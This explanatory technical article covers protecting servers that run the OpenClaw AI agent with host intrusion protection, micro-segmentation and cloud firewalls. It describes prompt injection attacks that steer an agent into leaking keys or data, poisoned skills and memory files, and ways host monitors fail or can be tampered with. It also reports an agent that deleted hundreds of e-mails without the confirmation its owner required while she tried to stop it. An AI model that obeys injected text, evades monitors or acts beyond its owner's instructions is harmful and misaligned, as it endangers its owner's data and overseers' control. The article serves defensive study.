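# Cloud security services for AI agent hosts: host intrusion protection, micro-segmentation and cloud firewalls

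## What is an AI agent host, and which cloud security products guard it?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so it can call tools and act on the results. The agent host is the machine that runs this software and its commands. It may be a physical server, a container or a virtual machine rented from a cloud provider. From the network it looks like any other server, with an operating system, open ports, user accounts and files worth stealing.

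Cloud customers used three kinds of product to protect servers long before AI agents existed. Host intrusion protection software monitors processes, files and logins on a machine, and raises alerts about suspicious activity or blocks it. Micro-segmentation, which some vendors sell as micro-isolation, uses rules to let each workload (a program or machine doing a job in the cloud) connect only to the named workloads it needs. A cloud firewall filters traffic between networks and the internet.

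All three products date from a time when a server's program fixed in advance how it would handle a stranger's input. On an agent host, the next command depends on what the model has just read, much of which comes from other people's e-mails, web pages and chat messages.

### From message to command

OpenClaw is a useful example because many people run it and it has had many problems. It is an open-source agent, formerly called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, that acts as a personal assistant through WhatsApp, Telegram, Discord or Slack. It was first released in November 2025, according to IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study from Singapore's media and telecoms regulator.

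Many owners rent a virtual machine to host the agent. *部署一个不间断的 OpenClaw 智能体*, the cloud provider Akamai's guide to deploying an always-on agent, uses a script to create a small machine, install OpenClaw, give it a dedicated user account, turn off password logins and configure a firewall. The owner enters a home or office IP address, and remote logins should come only from there. The machine needs no graphics processor because the model runs elsewhere and the host reaches it through the model provider's API. Once installed as a background service, the agent keeps working after the owner disconnects and restarts automatically when the machine reboots.

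Suppose the owner asks over Telegram which of last month's invoices are still unpaid. The message goes to the harness, the program around the model that passes it text, runs its tool calls and keeps its memory. In OpenClaw, a permanently running process called the gateway does most of this. A Tsinghua University Press textbook lists the gateway's duties as managing sessions, routing messages, coordinating tools, checking permissions and storing data locally. The harness sends the model the owner's message, the earlier conversation and a description of the available tools. The model can only return text, either an answer or a request to use a tool, such as running a shell command that searches the invoice folder. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and sends it all back to the model, which may request another tool. This repeats until the model returns an answer,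 which the harness posts to Telegram.

The operating system records that OpenClaw's user account started a search, but not the conversation that led to it. The record looks the same whether the owner asked for the search or a sentence in one of the invoices prompted it. The loop can also start without a message, because OpenClaw works on a schedule and can, for example, go through an inbox every morning, as TechRadar's *How to safely experiment with OpenClaw* explains.

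What an intruder would find on such a host is mostly what makes the agent useful. Alibaba Cloud's *Your OpenClaw might be compromised! Secure it now* goes through the tools and credentials one by one, and with the memory files that TechRadar describes the inventory looks like this:

- **Shell.** The `exec` tool runs arbitrary commands on the server, including ones that delete files or install malware.
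- **Browser.** The agent can log in to websites and take screenshots. Anyone who steals a logged-in session can use the account too.
- **Web requests.** The `web_fetch` tool sends a request to any address, which could be a machine on the private network or a collection point for stolen data.
- **Scheduled and remote jobs.** These are ordinary conveniences that also make good back doors.
- **Model key.** This is the credential for the model provider's API. A thief can run up charges on it.
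- **Connection token.** A program shows this secret to the gateway to prove that it may give orders. With it, an outsider can call the shell and the browser directly.
- **Memory files.** OpenClaw keeps its notes as plain Markdown text on disk, where the owner can edit them. So can anything else that runs under the same account.
- **Skills.** A skill is an installable package of instructions and code that gives the agent a new ability. Most third-party skills come from ClawHub, a public marketplace where any user can publish.

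From version 2026.3.2, a new OpenClaw installation starts with a restricted messaging profile that excludes the high-risk tools. But an owner who wants it to run commands on a server has to turn the shell back on.

Huawei Cloud's *Preparations*, the risk notice for its OpenClaw package, warns that the agent runs directly on its machine with the user's permissions, so whoever takes over the agent gains full control of the host. If the agent's account has no administrator rights, the attacker gains less than full control but can still reach everything in the list above. The virtual machine limits the loss. Huawei Cloud points out that a rented OpenClaw machine is separate from the customer's other systems, and advises keeping it isolated from them.

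### Break-ins, steering and plain mistakes

On 10 March 2026 China's national internet emergency centre, CNCERT, warned of four risks with OpenClaw: hidden instructions in web pages, mistaken operations, poisoned skills and software vulnerabilities (text in Huanqiu's *国家互联网应急中心发布关于OpenClaw安全应用的风险提示*). Grouping these risks by who causes the harm and how is more useful for choosing defences, and gives three sources.

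The most familiar threat is an outsider who breaks into the server. OpenClaw's gateway takes commands over a network port, by default 18789 in many versions. The software consultancy Thoughtworks warns in *So, you want to run OpenClaw?* that anyone who can reach that port can control the agent and inherits all its permissions. Early versions did not require a connection token. Even where a token was required, a flaw, CVE-2026-25253, let an attacker steal it and run code on the host after one click by the victim. TechRadar reports that researchers found over 17,500 internet-exposed instances affected before the fix. These are ordinary server attacks that don't depend on the model making a mistake, but they give the attacker control of an unusually well-equipped server.

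An outsider can also steer the agent without attacking the server. Prompt injection is text placed in material the agent reads, written so that the agent follows it as an instruction. In CNCERT's example, hidden text on a web page leads OpenClaw to give away the system's keys. The Hacker News' *OpenClaw AI Agent Flaws Could Enable Prompt Injection and Data Exfiltration* (2026) describes another case, found by the security company PromptArmor, in which injected text gets the agent to write a link to the attacker's domain with confidential data appended to the address. The host only has to send its owner the link in a Telegram or Discord chat. The messaging app then fetches the page to show a preview, and that request carries the data to the attacker even if nobody clicks the link.

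Malicious skills also belong here, although the owner installs them. Their instructions go to the model and their code runs with the agent's permissions, so the attacker can both steer the agent and run a program on the machine.

An agent can also cause damage without any outsider's involvement. In *Your OpenClaw agents can empty your inbox and leak your data*, Feig describes how a Meta director responsible for AI safety and alignment told an agent to clean up her inbox and "confirm before acting". It deleted hundreds of e-mails without asking while she tried to shut it down from another device. She had given the agent access to the mailbox, and deleting mail is part of what a mail-sorting agent does.

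Real incidents can combine these categories. For example, an attacker may steer an agent into installing a back door, then log in like any other intruder. The distinction is still useful because security products detect traces of a break-in much more readily than they detect an authorised account acting against its owner's wishes.

### How many hosts are exposed

A 13 March 2026 alert from China's National Network and Information Security Information Center gives some idea of the scale of the first two problems. The centre is under the Ministry of Public Security, according to Cui's *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (2026), so it is a different body from CNCERT. The alert, reproduced in Huanqiu's *极易成为网络攻击重点目标 “养龙虾”要警惕这五类安全风险* (2026), counts over 200,000 active OpenClaw instances on the internet worldwide, about 23,000 of them in mainland China. It also says that by default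 OpenClaw listens on 0.0.0.0:18789, requires no login from remote users, and stores API keys and chat records in plain text.

A program that listens on 127.0.0.1 accepts connections only from its own machine. According to Alibaba Cloud's *OpenClaw云部署问题总结(安全组限源保证安全性)*, one that listens on 0.0.0.0 accepts them on every network interface the machine has. If that machine is a rented server with a public address and no firewall rule blocking the port, anyone on the internet can try to connect.

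Other counts vary widely. Xiamen University Tan Kah Kee College's *OpenClaw安全性风险全链路分析及提示* cites a February figure of over 135,000 exposed instances from the security-rating company SecurityScorecard, while a March notice, Shanghai Jian Qiao University's *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示*, gives more than 340,000. Rapid adoption probably accounts for part of the gap, and the counts may well have used different definitions of an instance. A visible instance may still require authentication. TechRadar mentions researchers who found nearly a thousand public installations with no authentication, a tiny fraction of any of the larger totals. The 200,000 figure is best read as the number of hosts an attacker could find and probe.

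It is also a snapshot of March 2026, when the software was already changing. The Shanghai notice attributes the open default to older versions. Alibaba Cloud's security guide says that OpenClaw picks a random port from version 2026.2.9 onward, which makes a host harder to find by scanning for port 18789 but does not restrict who can connect to it.

The alert's figures on skills are more worrying in that owners install skills on purpose. Of 3,016 ClawHub skills examined, 336 contained malicious code, or about one in nine. Also, 2.9% of skills fetch and execute content from an outside server at run time. A skill's developer can therefore change what it does after the owner has reviewed and approved it, so even a careful review before installation gives little assurance.

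These numbers have also changed. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) reported hundreds of actively malicious skills at the start of February, including programs that steal passwords or give an attacker remote control. ClawHub then began screening skills with VirusTotal and a second scanner, ClawScan, and blocked downloads of any that either scanner flagged. Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied the marketplace from February to May 2026 and still found five malicious skills that the screening had missed. ClawHub removed them after the report. The figures of five and 336 come from different kinds of search, so they don't measure the rate of improvement, but they suggest that screening catches the cruder malicious skills and misses some of the evasive ones. Securities Times' *国家互联网应急中心提醒：部分智能体技能包（Skills）存在越狱和挖矿风险* reports a further,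 more recent warning from CNCERT that some skills carry a risk of jailbreaks (text that gets a model to drop its safety rules) and illicit cryptocurrency mining.

### Where the three products sit

The three product classes watch different places, and so each has different evidence to go on.

| Product | Position | What it observes | What it can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host intrusion protection | Inside the machine | Processes, file changes, logins | A malicious process or file, a suspicious login |
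| Micro-segmentation | Between machines in the same cloud estate | Which workload connects to which, and on what port | Any internal connection that no rule permits |
| Cloud firewall | At the network edge | Traffic between the network and the internet, in both directions | Inbound connections to closed ports, outbound connections to forbidden destinations |

A poisoned skill on the invoice-reading host might download a program that searches for a customer database on a neighbouring machine, then tries to send the model key and anything else it found to a server abroad. Host intrusion protection may catch the program when it is written to disk or starts. If the program is too new and unfamiliar to be detected, micro-segmentation can still block the connection to the database, since no rule allows the invoice-reading agent to reach it. The firewall can block the final transfer if the customer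 has given it an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations with all others blocked.

Defence in depth means using several controls so that one failure does not by itself cause the harm. It is worthwhile only to the extent that the controls fail for different reasons. In the example they do, because a program too new for the first product to recognise still has to cross the network. If the agent instead mails the key to a stranger from the owner's mail account, all three products may work properly and still have nothing to block, because no unfamiliar program runs and the traffic goes to a mail service that the owner has allowed.

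Of the three sources of harm, the products protect best against the break-in, which they were designed for. They can limit how far the damage from a steered agent spreads. They do very little about an agent that misreads its owner, although a segment rule will at least keep it away from a database it was never meant to reach.

### Who has to switch them on

Cloud contracts divide security work between the provider and the customer. Alibaba Cloud's *Best practices for ECS instance security*, which covers the company's rented virtual machines, describes a typical division. The provider protects the data centres and the virtualization platform, which keeps customers' machines separate from one another. The customer protects accounts, keeps information confidential and controls permissions. Under this division, the customer is responsible for nearly everything in the agent host's inventory, from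 the connection token to the skills. The customer also decides which ports a firewall leaves open, even when the provider built and runs the firewall.

Beginners tend to miss this, and OpenClaw has attracted a lot of beginners. CNCERT observed on 10 March that the main Chinese cloud platforms all offered one-click deployment. A provider that makes it this easy to put a powerful agent on a public address has some responsibility for what happens next, regardless of the contract. Some providers have acted on that responsibility. Akamai's script sets up the firewall along with the machine, and Alibaba Cloud's simpler class of server has a button that closes public access to OpenClaw.

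On 22 March 2026, China's CNCERT and the Cyberspace Security Association of China jointly issued guidelines on using OpenClaw safely, addressed to ordinary users, enterprises, cloud providers and developers. According to 蕭's *OpenClaw｜國家互聯網應急中心發布使用指南 提供安全防護建議*, the guidelines advise ordinary users to install OpenClaw on a dedicated device, virtual machine or container, keep it off their everyday work computers, run it without administrator rights and keep private data away from it.

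Enterprises should have management approve new agents and new high-privilege functions after a security assessment, keep tamper-proof audit logs of key operations, train staff, and rehearse for emergencies. They should also enable host intrusion prevention and similar measures on the servers where agents run. Host intrusion prevention is another name for host intrusion protection, the first of the three product classes.

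Under China's OpenClaw security guidelines, cloud providers should assess and harden their cloud hosts, deploy or connect security protection, and protect the supply chain and data. Newsgd's *China releases OpenClaw security guidance for users, cloud providers, developers* (2026) renders the second item as deploying and integrating "appropriate security protection capabilities", which could cover a firewall, a segmentation service or neither. Neither 蕭 nor UDN's *陸發布OpenClaw安全使用指南 辦公電腦不宜安裝*, which summarises the same guidelines, mentions micro-isolation or cloud firewalls. These accounts would not support a vendor's claim that the guidelines require all three products.

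Advice from China's industry ministry in March 2026, in Huanqiu's *工信部:使用“龙虾”“六要六不要”!*, comes close to describing micro-segmentation without using the term. For office use, the ministry tells companies to put OpenClaw on a separate network segment, isolate it from critical production systems and forbid unnecessary access across segments, devices and systems. It warns that an attack could otherwise spread sideways through the internal network to the databases and platforms connected to the agent.

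The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore gives the clearest official advice on outbound traffic, meaning connections that start on the host and leave its network. Its *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026), dated 28 May, tells organisations to send an agent's outbound connections through a proxy that enforces policy, so that they can control and audit every external request. A cloud firewall with an outbound allowlist does part of the same job. Thoughtworks considers strict outbound filtering the most underrated control for agent safety, because an agent that can reach the whole internet can also send data anywhere on it. The Singapore agency presents its measures as part of a broader defence in depth, and several of them fall outside network and host products. These are short-lived credentials, several agents with narrow access instead of one with broad access, and human approval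 for irreversible actions, which the system should enforce and not just the prompt request, as with the Meta director's instruction to "confirm before acting".

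## What does host intrusion protection see and stop on an agent host?

Every command an agent runs goes through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which starts processes, opens files and makes network connections for all other software. Host intrusion protection collects most of its evidence there, so it can see a program start even if the agent's harness leaves the command out of its own log.

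### From kernel event to alert

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a product of this kind called GuardDuty Runtime Monitoring. According to AWS's *How it works*, a sensor on each machine records process starts, file access and network connections, and sends them to AWS's servers. The servers analyse the events and issue a "finding" when something looks suspicious. AWS calls the sensor a "security agent", though it has nothing to do with language models. For container clusters, AWS built the sensor with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel whenever a chosen event occurs.

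AWS's *Collected runtime event types that GuardDuty uses* lists the fields recorded for each process, including the program's name, path and hash (a fingerprint of the file's contents), the user account, the working directory, the command line and the parent process that started it. For files, the sensor records the path and whether the program opened the file for reading or writing, and for connections, the remote address and port. It also collects DNS queries, the lookups that turn a domain name into an address.

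Each process record includes the process's parent, so the records form a tree. When the owner of an OpenClaw host asks about unpaid invoices, the tree runs from the gateway to a shell to a search program. Agents quickly produce large trees. In *AI coding agents are running on your machines*, Hernández and Lo Prete (2026) monitored three coding agents with Falco, an open-source detector that underlies the products of their employer, the security company Sysdig. In one session, the kernel recorded 64 program starts as an agent went through its loop five times in ten seconds to give the developer a single answer.

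A product can score such events in several ways. The simplest is to match signatures, as GuardDuty does when it compares a program's hash, or an address it contacts, with lists of known malicious ones. A rule describes a behaviour, such as opening a reverse shell, which connects out to an attacker's machine and takes commands from it. A baseline records what the machine normally does, as learned by the product or written by an administrator, and any departure from it raises an alert. GuardDuty also combines evidence. In an AWS example, a file download is only a weak signal by itself, but it can lead to a finding when combined with other steps that fit an attack.

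The response to a detection depends on the product and its settings. A GuardDuty finding is an alert, so a person or a script has to act on it. Other products can kill the process or cut the machine off from the network. Cutting it off is drastic but works well against a steered agent whose model runs elsewhere, because the harness loses contact with the model and the loop stops. Neither response undoes what the agent did before the alert, such as emailing a password to an attacker.

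### Scanning the disk from outside

Some products also inspect a machine without installing anything on it. Microsoft's Defender for Cloud takes a snapshot of a virtual machine's disk and analyses the copy elsewhere. Microsoft says this doesn't affect the running machine. According to Microsoft's *Configure vulnerability scanning with Defender Vulnerability Management*, the sensor on the host checks installed software continuously, while the snapshot scan runs every 24 hours. The daily scan looks for outdated software, exposed secrets and, on one paid plan, malware. According to Microsoft, it covers only machines that are running.

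The search for secrets may be the most useful part for an agent host. According to the March 2026 alert from China's police ministry, OpenClaw stores API keys in plain text by default. The scan described in Microsoft's *Protecting VM secrets* finds plaintext tokens, passwords and keys in files on the disk, so an owner can learn that the model key is stored where an attacker could find it.

Another advantage of snapshot scanning is that the host has no scanner for an attacker to switch off. But a malicious program that runs and deletes itself between two snapshots may leave nothing to find. A GuardDuty finding can also trigger a malware scan of the machine, and the scan report identifies the finding that triggered it, according to AWS's *Malware Protection for EC2 finding types*.

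### What it catches on an agent host

Host products do best where the suspicious event is something the agent has no reason to do.

Password guessing is the easiest attack to detect because it shows up in the operating system's login log, where a machine trying thousands of passwords looks very different from the owner logging in. *OpenClaw Server Intrusion Detection and Defense*, a guide from the Chinese provider Tencent Cloud, sets up Fail2ban, a small program that reads this log and blocks an address for an hour after three failed logins within ten minutes.

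Cryptocurrency miners are nearly as easy to detect, because an agent that sorts invoices shouldn't contact a mining pool, no matter who instructed it to. CNCERT has warned that some agent skills contain miners. GuardDuty has one finding type for a process that runs mining software and others for a process that contacts addresses associated with cryptocurrency. AWS's *GuardDuty Runtime Monitoring finding types* rates such contacts as high severity.

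GuardDuty gives the same high rating to the execution of a known malicious file. This covers many of the cruder malicious skills on ClawHub, because they include programs that security companies have already catalogued. But an exact hash match fails if the file is changed, because the hash changes too. Hash matching also doesn't work on a skill that consists only of written instructions to the model, because the skill contains no malicious program to match.

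Host intrusion protection finds unpatched software by comparing version numbers. Microsoft's sensor checks installed programs against a vulnerability database and reports new matches in near real time. This is useful on a host whose owner set it up with one click and hasn't logged in since. To cover the agent software and its plug-ins, the product must recognise them as installed programs, which is less certain for a fast-changing open-source project than for a web server.

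Changes to start-up files are harder to judge. An intruder who wants to keep access after a reboot may add a login key, a scheduled task or a start-up script. Administrators change the same files for good reasons, so GuardDuty reports a change only when it coincides with other suspicious activity. Scheduled tasks are even harder to judge on an agent host because people also use OpenClaw to schedule jobs.

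Some newer rules are specific to agents. Hernández and Lo Prete wrote one that raises an alert when any process outside the agent's process family touches the agent's configuration folder, which holds the access tokens. It catches ordinary malware looking for a model key, without anyone having to guess what the malware is for. A malicious skill may escape it because the agent starts the skill's code, which makes that code part of the family. Another of their rules flags an agent that someone has started with its safety prompts or sandbox turned off, so the alert comes before the agent has done anything.

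All of these rules depend on knowing which process is the agent. Hernández and Lo Prete had to work this out separately for each product, since Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex CLI look different in a process list. Behaviour alone is a poor way to identify an agent. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tried to find unapproved agents on one Windows workstation. They built harmless "twins", programs that behaved like agents but connected to a service other than a language model. Two rules based only on processes and connections flagged every twin. Their own detector also checked which service each program connected to. It flagged none of the twins and found each agent in most runs. The test was small, and the detector caught an intermittently active agent in only about one scan in three.

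### One record, two possible instructions

Identifying the agent's process is easier than telling an attack from the agent's normal work. GuardDuty reports a finding when a network-accessible process starts an interactive shell. This may mean a break-in on a web server, but it is close to normal behavior on an agent host, because OpenClaw's gateway listens on a port and starts shells all day, though usually to run a single command. AWS rates the finding as low severity, which is reasonable for servers in general but not much help on an agent host.

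Suppose the owner asks why the agent can no longer log in to the mailbox. The model requests a command to read the settings file, and the harness runs it. On another occasion, an invoice contains a hidden instruction to read the same file and put its contents in the agent's next chat message. The table uses invented values for some of the fields that GuardDuty collects.

| Field | The owner asked | The invoice asked |
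|---|---|---|
| Parent process | Shell started by the OpenClaw gateway | Shell started by the OpenClaw gateway |
| User account | openclaw | openclaw |
| Command line | `cat /home/openclaw/.env` | `cat /home/openclaw/.env` |
| Program hash | Standard `cat` program | Standard `cat` program |
| File opened | `/home/openclaw/.env`, read-only | `/home/openclaw/.env`, read-only |
| Next connection | Model provider, port 443 | Model provider, port 443 |
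| Start time | 09:14:07 | 09:31:52 |

The records of the two commands differ only in time. Adding a field for the instruction behind a command wouldn't be simple, because the kernel never receives the instruction. A rule against reading `.env` files would flag both commands, and a rule that allowed the first would also allow the second.

The sensor may be able to tell the two cases apart later, when data leaves the host. If the injected text makes the agent upload the file to an unfamiliar server, the sensor records the destination and may recognise it as malicious. But if the secret leaves in a Telegram message, the connection looks normal because the host connects to Telegram all day.

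In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026) built a small agent modelled on OpenClaw and attacked the memory, instruction and configuration files that shape its later behaviour. They compared each of 21 successful injected changes with a clean run of the same task. In all 21 attacks and all 21 clean runs, the host records identified the changed file and showed that the agent had changed it. The process tree was therefore an accurate record of who did what, but it could not be used to tell an attack from normal work.

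They also ran standard detectors on 55 attack runs and 60 normal ones. Some denominators are smaller because some methods could classify only some of the runs.

| Detector | What it examines | Attacks flagged | Normal runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Files before and after the run | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| Falco | System activity, against fixed rules | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
| STIDE | Unfamiliar sequences of requests to the kernel | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
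| UNICORN | Graph of processes and files | 35 of 41 | 35 of 47 |
| Decision tree | Size and timing of file writes, and related features | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 |

STIDE flagged nearly everything, so it caught all the attacks. AIDE flagged 32 of the 60 normal runs, exactly those in which the agent updated its own files. Detecting changes is all AIDE is designed to do. The decision tree raised few false alarms, but it could assess fewer than half of the attacks and missed a third of those.

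Chen and colleagues deliberately made this test hard for host products by choosing attacks on files that the agent has to be able to change, where harmful and harmless writes overlap most. The results provide little evidence about miners or password guessing, but they suggest which files a tool like AIDE should watch. Tencent Cloud's guide has it watch OpenClaw's program files, the skills folder and the login keys, all of which should change rarely and usually with the owner's knowledge. If it also watched the memory files, it would raise an alert whenever the agent took a note.

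### How many alerts would be real

Even a detector that looks accurate can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. The following numbers are invented to show the arithmetic.

An agent runs 400 commands a day, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. That makes four false alarms a day, or 400 in 100 days. In the same 100 days there is one attack, which the detector has a 90% chance of catching, so the expected number of true alarms is 0.9. The share of alerts that are real is then

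0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 400) ≈ 0.2%.

The owner would have to look at about 444 false alarms for each real one. Catching every attack would raise the share of alerts that are real only from 0.22% to 0.25%, so lowering the false-alarm rate would help much more. For half the alerts to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless command in 44,000.

Chen and colleagues' measurements of Falco lead to much the same result. Falco flagged 35% of normal runs and 78% of attacks. If one run in 1,000 were an attack (again an invented figure), about 0.2% of its alerts would be real. A company could tune the rules to reduce false alarms, but it would have to cut them several hundredfold before an alert was more likely to be real than false.

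People who receive four false alarms a day stop reading them or turn the rule off. AWS's documentation recommends suppression rules for findings that reflect expected activity, such as those from a machine that is meant to mine cryptocurrency. That makes sense for a miner, but suppressing "the gateway started a shell" on an agent host also removes the alert for every injected shell command.

Learned baselines are meant to reduce false alarms by adapting to each machine. Magallon (2026), in *Agentic AI tooling*, argues that they don't work for agents, because an agent can take different steps each time it does the same task, and because agents normally run shells and read files. Magallon writes for Sysdig, whose products rely on such baselines, so the admission is more credible than most vendor statements.

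Tencent Cloud's guide includes a script that saves a list of the processes on a healthy OpenClaw server and sends an e-mail whenever a later list contains a new one. An agent that uses a new program for a new task would trigger an alert. The script would also miss many short-lived processes, because it lists only what is running when it checks. The shells that Hernández and Lo Prete observed lasted a couple of seconds at most.

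Magallon's alternative is to restrict what the agent can do and watch for attempts to break those restrictions. If the container's settings allow writing only to one folder, an attempt to write elsewhere is worth an alert, however much the agent's behavior varies. This seems to me like sound engineering, but it shifts the work to whoever has to decide what access the agent needs.

In its guidance for OpenClaw hosts, Microsoft supplies a search that lists every shell or download tool an agent has started. It tells analysts to begin with those that installed packages, touched stored credentials or connected to unusual destinations.

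### Adding the conversation to the record

To tell the owner's request from one written in the invoice, a product needs the conversation as well as the process tree. It can get the conversation from the harness, as Sysdig AI Defense does. That product became generally available in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents*, it combines a kernel-level record with instrumentation inside the harness, which shows the tools and skills the agent calls, with what arguments and on what targets.

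Sysdig reports from early use that the kernel records about seven processes for every action an agent logs. This is a vendor's figure, and the ratio must vary with the task. The session that Hernández and Lo Prete captured had about 13 program starts per loop. Someone who reads only the agent's log misses most of what ran on the machine.

The product compares each action with the customer's policy and with what the agent's credentials can reach, so it treats reading a key to a test system as less serious than reading one that administers production. Policies start in alert mode. Once a team trusts them, the product can block an action, hold it for human approval, or kill a process that got past the check. Starting with alerts makes sense given the arithmetic above, because a false block interrupts someone's work. Sysdig's announcement contains no detection or false-alarm rates, so it isn't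 yet clear how much the added context improves on Falco's rules alone.

Google is also extending its host monitoring to agents hosted on its own platform. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* describes a service that analyses processes, scripts and libraries for signs of an attack.

The harness's record also includes actions that shell-only monitors miss. Many agents read and edit files through built-in functions that never start a shell, so *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), a study of agents that exceed their instructions, combines a log of shell commands with the agent's own event stream. A kernel sensor can still record the file access, but it appears under the harness's main process with no command line to explain it.

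But a manipulated harness might report falsely. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) captures the conversation without relying on the harness's reports. It places eBPF probes where the harness encrypts its messages to the model and decrypts the replies, so it can read both as plain text. It then matches each reply to the events that follow, using the process tree, the timing (a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds) and any file names or commands that appear in both. A second language model reviews the matched record to assess whether the actions fit the task.

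In a test of AgentSight, a coding agent had to download and build a program whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent read the system's list of user accounts and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and a second model flagged the sequence as an attack because it didn't fit the stated task. Monitoring slowed the agent by 2.9% on average. This was a single successful detection, and the test didn't measure how often the second model would flag a harmless run. The second model also has to read text the attacker wrote, so it may be vulnerable to prompt injection itself.

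Timing and process trees fail when an attack is delayed. Injected text can make an agent write a script and schedule it to run every hour. The operating system's scheduler then starts the script, perhaps long after the agent has exited, and nothing in the process tree connects the two. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving each new prompt a number, which passes to the processes that result from it and to any file they write. A process that later opens or runs the file also gets the number. When the scheduled script connects to the attacker, the number links that connection to the exchange that produced the script.

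Bao and colleagues tested this on a delayed reverse shell and on a poisoned instruction file that took effect in a later session, and traced both to their origin. The slowdown was at most 8%. They argue from AgentSight's design that it would have missed both attacks, but they didn't compare the two systems on them. They also haven't measured how often labels spread too far or get lost. Spreading too far is a danger on a busy host, where a widely used file could pass its label to much of the machine.

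*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tracks processes and files in a similar way but leaves out the conversation. In its test, an agent wrote a file that an unrelated program later read, and the agent's application log didn't contain this link. Agent-Warden reconstructed the link in all 30 runs of each of four set-ups, with a slowdown of 0.2% to 3.5%. Every run used the same prepared scenario, so the result shows that the tracking is repeatable, but not how well it handles varied scenarios. The labels can also disappear when the machine restarts or runs short of memory.

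With these tools, an investigator can see which exchange with the model led to a command, a large improvement on a bare process tree. Someone still has to read the exchange and decide whether the instruction was legitimate. That is fine for an investigation after the fact, but to block commands in real time, a policy or a second model has to make that decision, and nobody has yet published good error rates for either on a working agent host.

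### Keeping the sensor out of the agent's reach

An agent with full administrator rights could stop the host's sensor or tamper with the kernel the sensor relies on. Agent-Warden's design, for instance, assumes that the attacker has no kernel-level access. The agent should therefore run under its own account without administrator rights, and the sensor under a different account that the agent can't control. Sending events off the machine immediately, as GuardDuty does, preserves the evidence up to the moment of a takeover.

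Chen and colleagues transferred ownership of a memory file to the administrator account and made it read-only. The agent could no longer edit the file, but it could still delete or replace it because it had write access to the folder. Stricter Linux controls stopped all six kinds of change the researchers tried, but also blocked the agent's legitimate updates. The practical answer is to lock the program files, skills and start-up files, including their folders, and leave the memory writable but backed up.

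Backups must also be out of the agent's reach. In the same study, copies stored under the agent's own account were lost when the attack targeted them, while protected copies survived and restored the files exactly. The owner still has to choose a copy from before the attack, and loses anything the agent legitimately learned after that copy was made. According to Microsoft, a backup of OpenClaw's workspace folder leaves out the credentials, but a backup of the whole `.openclaw` folder includes them and must be protected accordingly.

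Microsoft also advises creating dedicated accounts for the agent and rebuilding the machine at the first sign of odd behaviour. The owner should replace the agent's keys and tokens at the same time, since a stolen token still works from the attacker's computer after the host is rebuilt.

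## What does micro-segmentation add around an agent host?

If no rule lets an invoice-reading agent connect to the payroll database, micro-segmentation blocks the connection whether the owner or an attacker gave the command. With a host sensor's alert, someone has to work out which of them gave it.

The first machine an intruder gets into often doesn't hold what they want, so they try to reach others on the same network. Security teams call this lateral movement. The US National Security Agency's guide *Advancing Zero Trust Maturity Throughout the Network and Environment Pillar* (2024) lists it among the most common techniques of attackers who have gained access. On a flat network, where every machine can connect to every other, an attacker may need only a working password or an unpatched service to move to another machine.

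Zero trust is a design principle meant to prevent this by giving a machine no special treatment for being inside the company's network. NIST, the US standards agency, set out the idea in Special Publication 800-207 (2020). *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust Part One* (2025), from the US civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, applies that publication's ideas to segmentation. A zero trust network refuses connections unless a policy allows them, and its designers assume that an attacker is already inside.

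### From a map of connections to a list of permitted pairs

CISA's method has four phases: choose what to segment, find out what it depends on, decide on the rules, and deploy them. CISA suggests starting with systems that are easy to segment and moving to critical ones after gaining experience. A new agent host is a good early candidate because few other systems depend on it yet.

A company can find the dependencies by recording the host's connections for a while. CISA advises listing both what the host uses and what uses the host, then checking that the list is complete. Two weeks of recording in the middle of a month would miss a job that runs on the first. The recording can also include connections the agent doesn't need. If a poisoned skill is already copying files to a neighbouring machine, that connection will look like a normal dependency, so someone has to ask why the agent needs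 each connection.

The company then labels its workloads by what they do, for example "invoice agent", "tool server" or "payroll database". A tool server is a separate machine or program that provides tools to an agent over the network. Labels last longer than network addresses, which change whenever the cloud replaces a machine. Each rule names two workloads that may connect and the port they may use, such as "invoice agent to invoice database, port 5432".

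CISA suggests running the rules in a permissive mode before enforcing them. This mode reports violations but lets the traffic through, which reveals forgotten dependencies without disrupting anyone's work. One US agency in CISA's examples refined each policy this way and had a small group of users test the result. Once a company switches to enforcement, the network refuses every connection that isn't on the list. CISA also recommends keeping a way to go back to the old rules.

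Writing such a list is easier than building the behavioural baselines that Magallon considers unsuitable for agents, because the invoices stay in the same database whatever commands the agent uses to check them.

### Where the rules are enforced

The same permitted pair can take effect at several places, and each has a different weakness when an agent is on the machine.

| Method | What a rule can name | Main advantage | Weakness on an agent host |
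|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud security group | Addresses, ports, other security groups | Works outside the machine, so local administrator rights can't turn it off | Treats all programs on the machine alike |
| Host firewall | Addresses, ports, local user accounts | Can give the agent's account less access than other accounts | An agent with administrator rights can change it |
| Kubernetes network policy | Labelled groups of containers | Follows containers when the cluster moves or replaces them | Does nothing if the cluster's network plug-in doesn't support it |
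| Process or workload identity | A particular program, or a workload with its own certificate | Can tell apart two programs that use the same port | Can't tell who instructed the permitted program |

A cloud security group is a set of inbound and outbound rules that the provider's network applies to a virtual machine. Owners tend to forget the outbound rules. On AWS, a new group allows all outbound connections by default, so an agent on that machine can reach any neighbouring machine that accepts its connections.

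Kubernetes, which runs containers across a group of machines, also lets every container group connect to every other by default. Once a policy selects a container group for incoming or outgoing traffic, the cluster blocks any traffic in that direction that no policy allows.

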